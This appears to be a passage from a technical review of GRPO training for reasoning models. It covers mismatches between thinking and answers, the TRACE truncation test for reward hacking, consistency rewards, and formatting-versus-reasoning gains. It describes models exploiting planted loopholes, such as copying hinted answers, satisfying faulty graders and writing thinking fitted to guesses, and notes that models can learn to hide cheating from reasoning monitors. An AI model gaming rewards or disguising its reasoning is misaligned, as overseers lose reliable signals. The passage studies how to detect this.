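In one of these outputs, the question is whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. The model reasons that the trailer is closer, then correctly answers "traffic cone". About one in six of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers on PuzzleVQA came with thinking that didn't lead to the answer. Inconsistency between the thinking and the answer also persisted throughout training and often grew.

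The 100% for the smallest model probably reflects incomplete or vacuous reasoning, which Cao and colleagues suggest small models write and which the judge would mark as "None". The model still answered 51% of the puzzles correctly, so it is hard to believe that it contradicted itself every time. A developer who copies this test should report "None" separately from contradictions. The results for a fourth benchmark, MathVision, are hard to use because the paper gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B an inconsistency rate of 15.8% in its main results, but the figures in its breakdown add up to 60.7%.

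Other measurements vary widely. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) reports that thinking and answer agreed in only 57.9% of outputs after ordinary GRPO. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the same model before and after GRPO. Agreement fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a set of questions about videos. Human experts who checked 50 outputs per benchmark also found a fall, but of just three outputs on one benchmark and two on the other.

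A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer isn't always a sign of gaming. Huang and colleagues examined Video-R1-7B, a published video model, on MMVU and found that 18.4% of its outputs had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had wrong reasoning but a correct answer. Correct reasoning with a wrong answer earns no accuracy reward, so it looks more like a mistake in choosing the option. It still harms training, because a below-average reward also makes the correct reasoning less probable.

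*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) uses "inconsistency" in a different sense. It samples several answers after each thinking section and counts the cases where the thinking and the answer have advantages of opposite sign, which is about 25% on two tasks. Because it doesn't compare the text of the thinking with the answer, a good derivation followed by an answer that happens to be wrong would count as inconsistent.

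These comparisons show that rewarding tags and correct answers doesn't prevent the mismatch. They don't show that rewarding tags causes it, because none of them includes a run without the format reward. Almost all the rates come from models that work with images or video, and they may be different for text-only mathematics.

### Cutting the thinking short

A model can pass the consistency test by guessing an answer and writing thinking that agrees with it. To detect this, the developer has to alter the thinking and check whether the answer changes.

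Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, do this with a method called TRACE. They reason that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than solving the problem, so a model that is exploiting one should be able to collect its reward early in the thinking section. For each output, TRACE works as follows:

1. It cuts the thinking section off after a certain percentage of its length.
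2. It adds a closing think tag and an opening answer tag, so the model has to answer at once.
3. It samples several answers (five in mathematics) and averages their rewards.
4. It repeats this at other cut-off points, plots the average reward against the percentage kept, and takes the area under the curve.

If $\bar R(x)$ is the average reward when the model keeps a fraction $x$ of its thinking, the score is

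$$S = \int_0^1 \bar R(x)\,dx$$

A score near 1 means the model could have earned the reward almost from the start. The examples below use made-up outputs and five cut-offs, with straight lines between the points.

| Output | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working that leads to the answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Answer copied from a hint in the prompt | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
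| Answer found halfway, then padding | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Easy question, honest working | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

To test the method, Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes and trained models until the models exploited them. In mathematics, one loophole put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number, and another made the grader accept any negative number. In programming, one loophole was a solution in the prompt that the model was told not to use, and another made the grader pass any program containing the word "else".

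An output counted as an exploit if it earned the reward only because of the loophole. When the loophole was a hint, the test was whether the model failed once the hint was replaced with a wrong one. When it was a faulty grader, the output was graded again with a sound one.

These exploits were hard to detect. Some models solved the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. In a question about triangles in a cube, the model could already give the hinted answer when its thinking was cut off early, yet the full thinking first reached a different, wrong number and then changed it to match the hint, which would have looked like an honest correction to a reader. Neither the length of the thinking nor the drift from the starting model revealed the exploits, since both changed in similar ways whether or not a model was exploiting a loophole.

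Wang, Joshi and colleagues set TRACE's threshold at the model's average score before training. The next table compares TRACE with a language model that reads the thinking and looks for signs of cheating. F1 combines the share of flagged outputs that were exploits with the share of exploits that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The 2026 results come from *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, by Wang, Pham and colleagues, one of whom also worked on TRACE.

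| Test | Year | TRACE, F1 | Reading the text, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer hidden in the prompt | 2025 | close to 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Programming, solution in the prompt | 2025 | 0.6 | below 0.1 |
| Mathematics, early in training | 2026 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |
| Programming, solution in the prompt | 2026 | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Logic questions with multiple-choice answers | 2026 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |

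TRACE did better than reading the text in every row, but its near-perfect result came from the 2025 mathematics test, which began only once the exploiting model was getting more reward than an honest one. TRACE was much weaker in the 2026 test, which covered the period when the model was still learning to exploit and a developer would most want to know. Wang, Pham and colleagues reach about 0.8 on programming and logic with their own method, which groups outputs by the parameter changes each thinking section would cause and then labels each group from 16 examples. Their method takes more work to set up and does poorly once more than 90% of outputs are exploits.

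These tests also had an advantage that a real run doesn't offer, because their planted loopholes gave away all or nearly all of the answer. A subtler shortcut may require some reasoning before it earns a reward.

### When an early answer proves nothing

The easy question in the made-up example gets the highest score, although nothing is wrong with it. A model that has memorized 12 × 13 can answer before it writes any working, so the working explains the answer to the reader. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If a model can solve a task in one step or guess the answer from the context, its thinking will justify the answer rather than compute it. They saw models rely less on their thinking after training on multiple-choice questions and on the kind of truth-teller puzzle that *Logic-RL* used, which has few possible answers.

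Padding also raises the score. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to keep writing after it has found the answer, and the third row of the example would then look suspicious even though the first half of the thinking was necessary. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) separates these cases by tracking an estimate of the model's commitment to the answer from step to step. It uses the term premature convergence for cases where the estimate settles on the answer at least two steps before the text states it. Its closest thing to a measurement of filler is the category of confabulated steps, where the text continues but the estimate hardly moves.

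A few precautions make the truncation test easier to interpret:

- Run it on the same questions before and after training. A question that the starting model already answered with no thinking can't show much, so it is best to set those aside.
- Look at the two ends of the curve as well as the area. If average accuracy with the thinking removed is the same as with all of it, the thinking section isn't improving the answers on those questions.
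- Follow up a high score with a change to the question, such as different numbers or a wrong hint. A model that has simply become better at the task should still get the altered question right.
- Ask for the answer itself instead of an option letter where possible.

Huang and colleagues ran a related test in which they kept the thinking fixed, shuffled the answer options and asked the model again. If the thinking supports a particular answer, the model should pick that answer in its new position. On VideoMME, another video benchmark, the fine-tuned model did so only 12.5% of the time before GRPO and 25.6% afterwards. They attribute this to thinking sections that end with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)", from which the model copied the letter even though it now belonged to a different option. So the answer depended on the thinking, but only on its last few words. Removing that closing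 sentence before the shuffle would give a fairer test of the rest of the thinking.

TRACE can't be used on an output that has no thinking to cut. In one of the programming tests, the smallest model exploited the grader by skipping the thinking section, so Wang, Joshi and colleagues had to leave that model out.

### Comparing correct and incorrect outputs

Another approach is to check whether the content of the thinking differs between right and wrong answers. This takes almost no computing power, but it gives weaker evidence.

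In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions and tested each one on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, alongside fixed rewards for format and correctness. The best single function gives 3 points for at least three lines of thinking, 2 for two lines, 1 for one line and −1 for none. Those 3 points equal the top reward for a correct answer and don't depend on what the lines contain, so the model has a strong incentive to pad its thinking.

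They therefore audited the trained model on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K.

| | All outputs | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lines of thinking | 6.13 | 6.47 | 5.51 |
| Share of lines with arithmetic | not given | 0.63 | 0.51 |

The average of six lines is twice the three that the reward requires, and at least 90% of outputs had three lines or more. This rules out the crudest exploit, in which the model writes three perfunctory lines and stops. Lines beyond the third earn no extra reward, so the model had no direct incentive to write six. These figures make it unlikely that most of the text was stock phrases.

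The audit provides less evidence about other kinds of padding. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that a model padding with empty lines would show no difference between correct and incorrect outputs, or the opposite difference. But the reward's code skips empty lines, so nobody should expect that exploit. The code does count a repeated sentence each time it appears, and it counts one calculation spread over three lines as three, but the audit doesn't test for either kind of padding.

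The problems themselves could also explain the comparison with incorrect outputs, because a problem that translates easily into sums will produce more arithmetic and more correct answers whether or not the model uses what it writes. The pattern that detects arithmetic matches a number, an operator and another number, so it would count incorrect sums such as `12 * 13 = 146`. Without the same counts for the model before training, or for one trained without the line reward, we can't tell whether the reward changed the thinking. Ahmadi and colleagues accept that subtler exploits remain possible.

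A developer can improve this comparison without extra sampling, because GRPO already samples several rollouts per question. Pairing correct and incorrect outputs to the same question removes differences in difficulty. The paired comparison still can't identify a justified guess, since the model can write flawless arithmetic for an answer it has already chosen, so the developer needs a test that alters the thinking.

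### Paying for better thinking

Once a developer can score the thinking, it is tempting to add the score to the reward. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, do this for models that read images. A judge, Gemini, answers three yes-or-no questions about each thinking section: whether the logic holds, whether the claims fit the image and the question, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The thinking reward is the average of the three. A separate reward is 1 if the model correctly decides whether the question needs thinking. The total is

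$$R = 0.9 \cdot R_{\text{decision}} \cdot R_{\text{think}} \cdot R_{\text{answer}} + 0.1 \cdot R_{\text{format}}$$

Because the scores are multiplied, good reasoning adds nothing to the reward unless the answer is correct, and poor reasoning lowers the reward for a correct answer. The rule is less strict than the logical AND gate Shu and colleagues compare it to, because it averages the results of the three questions about the thinking. A correct answer still earns $0.9 \times 2/3 + 0.1 = 0.7$ if the thinking passes on logic and facts but contradicts the answer. The reward for a correct answer falls to 0.1 only if the thinking fails all three questions.

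The ablation compares this with a model that earned no reward for its thinking. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Answer reward | *SAIL-RL* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 55.0 | 58.2 | +3.2 |
| LogicVista | 61.4 | 63.8 | +2.4 |
| MathVision | 47.3 | 49.4 | +2.1 |
| DynaMath | 36.7 | 38.3 | +1.6 |

The scores all rose, and two Qwen2.5-VL models also improved by 1.7 to 3.1 points on three benchmarks. The gains are modest, though, and the scores for *SAIL-RL* match those of the complete system, so part of the gains may come from the reward for deciding when to think. Adding the rewards instead of multiplying them lowered the MathVision score to 46.1%, below that of the model with no thinking reward.

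Shu and colleagues also plotted the judge's scores for agreement between thinking and answer during training. With the answer reward alone, agreement fell late in the run, which is useful evidence because the model wasn't being rewarded for the judge's score. Agreement stayed nearly perfect with the thinking reward, but this is harder to interpret because the model was rewarded for exactly that score.

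The drawback of this method is that it trains the model to write thinking that the judge accepts. A fluent derivation written to fit a correct guess passes all three questions and earns the full reward of 1. In earlier results, "Thought process:" was enough to get some judges to accept a response, though *SAIL-RL*'s detailed questions should be harder to satisfy.

Experiments by Cao and colleagues show that rewarding consistency can lower accuracy. They trained a small classifier to recognise inconsistent outputs and rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B for passing it, normalising that reward separately from the others. Inconsistency on PuzzleVQA fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, while accuracy rose only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.6%. When they instead added the consistency reward directly to the total, inconsistency fell to 0.6%, but accuracy also fell, to 75.3%. On CVBench, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead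 of the classifier made the model more consistent, but its accuracy was 2.9 points lower and more of its outputs were consistent but wrong.

A model can become consistent by answering in line with its thinking, or by writing thinking to fit its answer. The consistency reward gives both the same score, so it can replace contradictions with guesses that have thinking written to support them, which are harder to detect. The truncation test could distinguish the two, if the developer hasn't used it as part of the reward.

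A badly chosen content reward can even create the mismatch between thinking and answer. One of the 50 functions that Ahmadi and colleagues tried gave −1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the thinking section and +1 if it didn't, to stop the model copying the answer into its reasoning. The model learned to keep the correct answer out of its reasoning and then guess, and its accuracy fell to 5.5%. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) describes a subtler case under ordinary GRPO. Given a polynomial that equals $n/(n^2-1)$ for $n$ from 2 to 7, and asked for its value at 8, the model wrote a meaningless formula that evaluated to 8/63. Substituting 8 directly into the expression gives the same value, so the model may have guessed the answer that way and added the formula for show. The paper suggests that nonsense of this kind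 sometimes earned a reward in training, which is plausible but hard to establish from one output.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues advise caution about penalising outputs with a high TRACE score. They expect a model trained with this penalty to learn to exploit loopholes in a way that shows only when the thinking is complete, much as models have learned to hide cheating from monitors that read their reasoning. They haven't tested this, but it is safer to run the truncation and consistency tests on a few hundred outputs at each checkpoint and leave their results out of the reward. If the scores get worse, the developer can look for the loophole in the questions or the grader and close it there.

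## Telling a formatting gain from a reasoning gain

A benchmark counts a solution as correct only if the answer extractor can find the answer. Training can therefore raise the score by teaching the model to put its answers where the extractor can find them, without making it better at solving problems.

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in a benchmark and puts its answer in the required place in 70% of its outputs, and the two are independent. Its score is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If training makes the formatting perfect, the score rises to 60%, even though the model solves no more problems. An improvement in problem-solving can produce the same score.

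| | Problems solved | Answers in the required place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| After a formatting gain | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| After a reasoning gain | 86% | 70% | 60% |

One way to separate a formatting gain from a reasoning gain is to reward the model only for format. If that produces most of the gain from training with the full reward, then most of the gain didn't depend on rewarding correct answers.

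### How far format-only training gets

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained six models on mathematics problems with GRPO and compared three rewards. The first gave 1 for a correct answer. The second, a format reward, gave 1 for a box with valid mathematical content, whether or not the answer was right. A box containing 3/2 passed, while an empty box or one containing `x +* 2` failed. This reward did not check for think tags. The third combined the format reward with a length reward that was highest when the output used half of the allowed length.

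The table gives average scores, in percent, on MATH500 and two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The last column divides the gain from the format reward by the gain from the correctness reward.

| Starting model | Before | Format only | Format and length | Correctness | Format-only share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 | 87% |
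| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (from Llama-3.1) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 | 44% |

A reward that ignored the answers produced more than three quarters of the gain on the Qwen and DeepSeek models but about half on the other two, so the result depends heavily on the starting model.

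On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format-only run improved about as fast as the correctness run for about 15 steps, which produced roughly 85% of the improvement. The format-only run then levelled off, as expected once nearly every rollout earns the format reward.

The length reward added between 0.1 and 5.3 points to the format-only scores. With it, the 7-billion-parameter model outscored the one trained on correct answers, 56.8% to 53.0%. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and two of them account for more than half of that difference.

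Xin and colleagues also measured both format and accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, so we can roughly split the gain into formatting and reasoning. The last column is the second divided by the first. It assumes that no malformed output counted as correct.

| | Well formed | Correct | Correct among well formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.3% | 61.7% | 70.7% |
| Format only | 96.3% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
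| Correctness | 95.0% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

Let $c$ be the share of outputs that are well formed and $a$ the accuracy among them, so the score is $S = ca$. The change from before training (1) to after (2) is then

$$S_2 - S_1 = (c_2 - c_1)\,a_1 + c_2\,(a_2 - a_1)$$

The first term is the gain from better formatting and the second is the gain from better answers. In the format-only run, formatting accounts for 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained. In the correctness run, it accounts for 5.4 of 12.3, which leaves 6.9 points for better answers. So the correctness reward taught the model more than how to box its answers, but nearly half of the gain on this benchmark came from formatting.

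Formatting can matter more when the output is a call to an external tool. A malformed call fails, so a formatting gain is also a real gain for the user. In *MCP Bridge* (2025), Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad trained two Qwen3 models to make such calls. In their ablation, the 4-billion-parameter model reportedly reached an F1 of 67.1% with the format reward alone and 67.4% with both format and correctness rewards. The 0.3-point difference is too small to show that the correctness reward helped.

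Format-only training can also make a model much less accurate. A small experiment in 2026 trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school problems. When only the answer tags earned a reward, format compliance rose from 43.8% to 100% and accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. The accuracy measure used the last number anywhere in the output, so misplaced answers are unlikely to explain the fall. The model may have dropped its working or copied the sample answer from the prompt, since the reward discouraged neither.

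With a reward weighted 70% on accuracy and 30% on format, format compliance rose from 39.0% to 83.8% and accuracy from 25.8% to 32.5%. The experiment used one random seed and 50 evaluation questions, too few to rank rewards that differ by several points. The 20-point drop is too large to be sampling error on the questions, but another seed might have given a different result.

### The format reward in *Spurious Rewards*

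*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used GRPO to train ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with rewards that had no useful connection to the right answer. The format reward required only one non-empty box in the output. A random reward gave each output 1 or 0 with equal probability, and an "incorrect" reward gave credit only for matching a wrong answer.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. After 300 steps, its score had risen by:

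| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Chosen wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format | 13.8 |

The format reward produced nearly half the gain that rewarding correct answers did, but less than random rewards did. Its gain was 22.0 points at step 150 and then shrank later in training.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with the format reward, but the Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with uninformative rewards. A developer who tested a format reward only on Qwen could easily conclude that it teaches reasoning in general.

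Shao, Li and colleagues attribute much of the Qwen result to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions in words. Training with the format reward raised the share of solutions with code to 93%. The next table tracks the 500 problems over the first 150 training steps.

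| Before → after | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 314 | 60.8% | 67.5% | 21 |
| Words → code | 152 | 23.7% | 78.3% | 83 |
| Words → words | 23 | 56.5% | 91.3% | 8 |
| Code → words | 11 | 63.6% | 45.5% | −2 |

Three quarters of the extra correct answers came from problems where the model switched from words to code. Llama models never wrote code on these problems, so training had no coding behavior to reinforce. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code 98% of the time but was less accurate with code than with words.

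Clipping in GRPO can make a random reward strengthen a model's existing habits. Without clipping, the expected effect of random rewards is zero, because on average they favour no output over another. If clipping limits a token to 1.2 times its old probability, a token at 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024, while a token at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The update therefore tends to concentrate probability on tokens that were already likely. When clipping was removed, random rewards gave no improvement on average, although a few runs improved by chance.

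Clipping can't be the main reason format-only training works, though. Xin and colleagues made one update per batch of rollouts, so in principle the clipping limit never applied, and they still saw large gains.

### Baselines that are too low

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published a critique of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's score for the model before this training with the developer's official figure or with a standardised evaluation. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was much too low, and in several the trained model scored below a properly measured starting model.

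Prompts that ask for the wrong format, weak answer extraction, poor sampling temperatures and short output limits can all lower the untrained model's score without affecting its ability. If training mainly teaches the model to cope with a particular evaluation, a better prompt could achieve the same gain without training.

Published results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 show how large a formatting gain can be. The 69.0% figure is from the template tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, and the others are from the two format-only studies above.

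| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, Qwen's own prompt | 49.4% and 50.8% |
| Untrained, same prompt, temperature 0.6 | 61.7% |
| Untrained, response forced to begin "Let's solve this using Python." | 64.4% |
| Untrained, question alone | 69.0% |
| Trained with a format reward | 63.2% and 72.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 74.6% and 78.5% |

The format reward in *Spurious Rewards* appears to add 13.8 points to a baseline of 49.4%. One fixed opening sentence could have added 15 points without any training. Training on correct answers still appears to help when compared with the best untrained score, but by roughly 6 to 10 points instead of 24 to 29. These figures are approximate because they compare results from different evaluation programs.

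*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* shows the same problem within a single paper. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, format-only training raised the score on the MATH dataset from 50.8% to 72.8%, a gain of 22.0 points. At a temperature of 0.6, it raised the score from 61.7% to 70.1%, a gain of only 8.4 points. The gains differ mainly because the untrained model's score depended much more on temperature than the trained model's did. At the start of training, the model's outputs were highly repetitive, with boxes stacked one after another, and greedy decoding may have made this worse.

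Chandak and colleagues weaken their critique by mostly comparing published numbers instead of rerunning the models, so the starting and trained scores come from different evaluations. The trained model might also do better with the improved settings. They acknowledge that comparing a baseline prompted with worked examples to a trained model without them isn't entirely fair, but argue that training should at least beat a prompt that requires no training. Evaluating both models under the same well-chosen settings would address both problems.

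*Spurious Rewards* itself acknowledges that the starting score is sensitive to the prompt. In one of its experiments, a prompt of meaningless placeholder text significantly improved the untrained model's accuracy. In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao, Li and colleagues still report the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points, but add that large gains on Qwen can occur without any real improvement in capability.

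### Readable answers, old habits or new ability

A higher score after training can have at least three explanations. The extractor may find more of the answers, the model may make more use of a method it learned in pretraining, or it may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

The strongest evidence that gains come from more readable answers is in the format-only runs by Xin and colleagues, where better format compliance accounts for about three quarters of the gain on MATH500 at temperature 0.6. The speed of the gain also fits this explanation, because 15 steps is very little time to learn mathematics but enough to learn to write one valid box and stop.

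*Spurious Rewards* provides the best evidence that the gain comes from habits the model already had. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was rewarded for a boxed answer only if the output contained no Python, and it stopped improving. If the original gain had come only from boxing answers, the model should still have improved, because the reward still required a box.

That test isn't conclusive, because forbidding Python also takes away the model's better method. A gain from more readable answers could have offset the loss from not using code. The table of problems whose solutions switched from words to code doesn't separate the two explanations either, because it doesn't show how many of the original solutions in words had a readable answer. Some of the jump from 23.7% to 78.3% could therefore come from better formatting.

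Memorised answers would be especially misleading. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) raises the possibility that Qwen2.5 saw benchmark problems in pretraining, in which case almost any reward might help it recall them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards activate these memorisation shortcuts, and looks for the layers responsible. But its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also happen if training only made the model's answer readable.

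Newer problems are a better test of memorisation, but results on them are mixed. *Spurious Rewards* found that the gains from uninformative rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which appeared after the models. Xin and colleagues found that format-only training raised the AIME 2025 score from 3.3% to 16.7% (from one problem to five), the same score as training on correct answers. On three benchmarks they consider uncontaminated, the average rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and to 16.3% with correct answers. Memorisation therefore can't explain the whole format gain, since a readable answer helps on new problems too.

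Evidence of new ability is much weaker. Xin and colleagues gave each model 64 attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.3% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| Format only | 66.7% | 94.0% | 91.6% |
| Correctness | 73.3% | 94.4% | 90.4% |

The untrained model could already solve nearly everything the trained models could, though less reliably. The largest difference is three AIME problems. The test is limited because two of the benchmarks leave little room for improvement and 64 attempts allow some lucky guesses. The gain from rewarding correct answers is still useful, because a user who asks once benefits from a model that is right more often, even if the untrained model was sometimes right.

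Readable answers and habits the model already had explain the results of format-only training without any new ability. How much each contributes probably varies with the model, the prompt and the sampling settings. The remaining 6.9-point gain on MATH500 suggests that rewarding correct answers improves the answers themselves, but these short runs don't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

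### How to run the comparison

A developer can test for a formatting gain with the outputs from an ordinary evaluation plus one extra training run.

Scoring the same outputs with a strict and a lenient extractor can show how much of a gain comes from formatting. The strict extractor accepts an answer only in the required layout, while the lenient one looks for the model's final answer wherever it appears. If training raises the strict score by 18 points and the lenient score by 2, the gain is mostly formatting. If both rise by 18, formatting isn't the main cause.

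The lenient extractor mustn't accept any matching number in the working. In the small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the same 500 outputs received very different scores:

| Extractor | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct number anywhere in the output | 38.4% |
| Last number in the output | 26.6% |
| Number inside answer tags | 9.2% |
| Judge model that read each output for its final answer | 28.0% |

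The judge agreed with a person on 48 of 50 outputs. Developers should also check any lenient extractor by hand, on outputs from before and after training, because its errors may change if training changes the layout.

To test the untrained model fairly, the developer should try several prompts, including the question alone and a prompt with a few worked examples, and use the recommended temperature and an output limit long enough for the model to finish. The developer should choose the settings on a separate set of questions, because choosing them on the test questions would inflate the baseline. The trained model should be tested the same way. In the small experiment, changing from sampling to greedy decoding raised the untrained model's last-number score from about 27% to 44%, which was more than any accuracy gain from training.

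The main run should be compared with a format-only control, which starts from the same model and uses the same questions, number of steps and optimiser settings, but replaces the accuracy reward with the format check. The difference between the two final scores estimates how much rewarding correctness added. The control may not need the full number of steps if its score has clearly levelled off, as it did after 15 steps in the runs by Xin and colleagues. With clipped updates, a run with random rewards is also useful. Shao, Li and colleagues recommend both controls as standard baselines, along with tests on several model families.

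**Accuracy among well-formed outputs is worth reporting, along with its bias.** It excludes the direct effect of formatting, but the well-formed outputs from before training may not be a fair sample. Hard problems lead to longer reasoning, which more often hits the length limit before the answer. In the made-up example below, half the problems are easy and half are hard, and training changes only the formatting.

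| | Solved | Well formed before | Well formed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard problems | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| All problems | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Accuracy among well-formed outputs | | 73% | 60% |

The model solves the same number of problems as before, but its accuracy among well-formed outputs falls by 13 points because the hard problems now count in full. The bias can also go the other way. If training makes the model run out of space on more of the hard problems, those problems drop out of the calculation and accuracy among the remaining outputs rises.

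The split of the MATH500 gain above has the same weakness, so the 6.4 points attributed to formatting and the 2.0 attributed to better answers are estimates. If the newly well-formed outputs came from harder problems, formatting contributed less than 6.4 points and better answers contributed more than 2.0.

Comparing the two models within each difficulty level reduces this bias. Grading a sample of the malformed outputs by hand helps more, because it shows how many contained a correct answer that the strict extractor missed. If those outputs are mostly right before training, better formatting can explain a large gain. If they are mostly wrong or unfinished, adding tags wouldn't have helped, and the developer should check the length limit or the reasoning itself.
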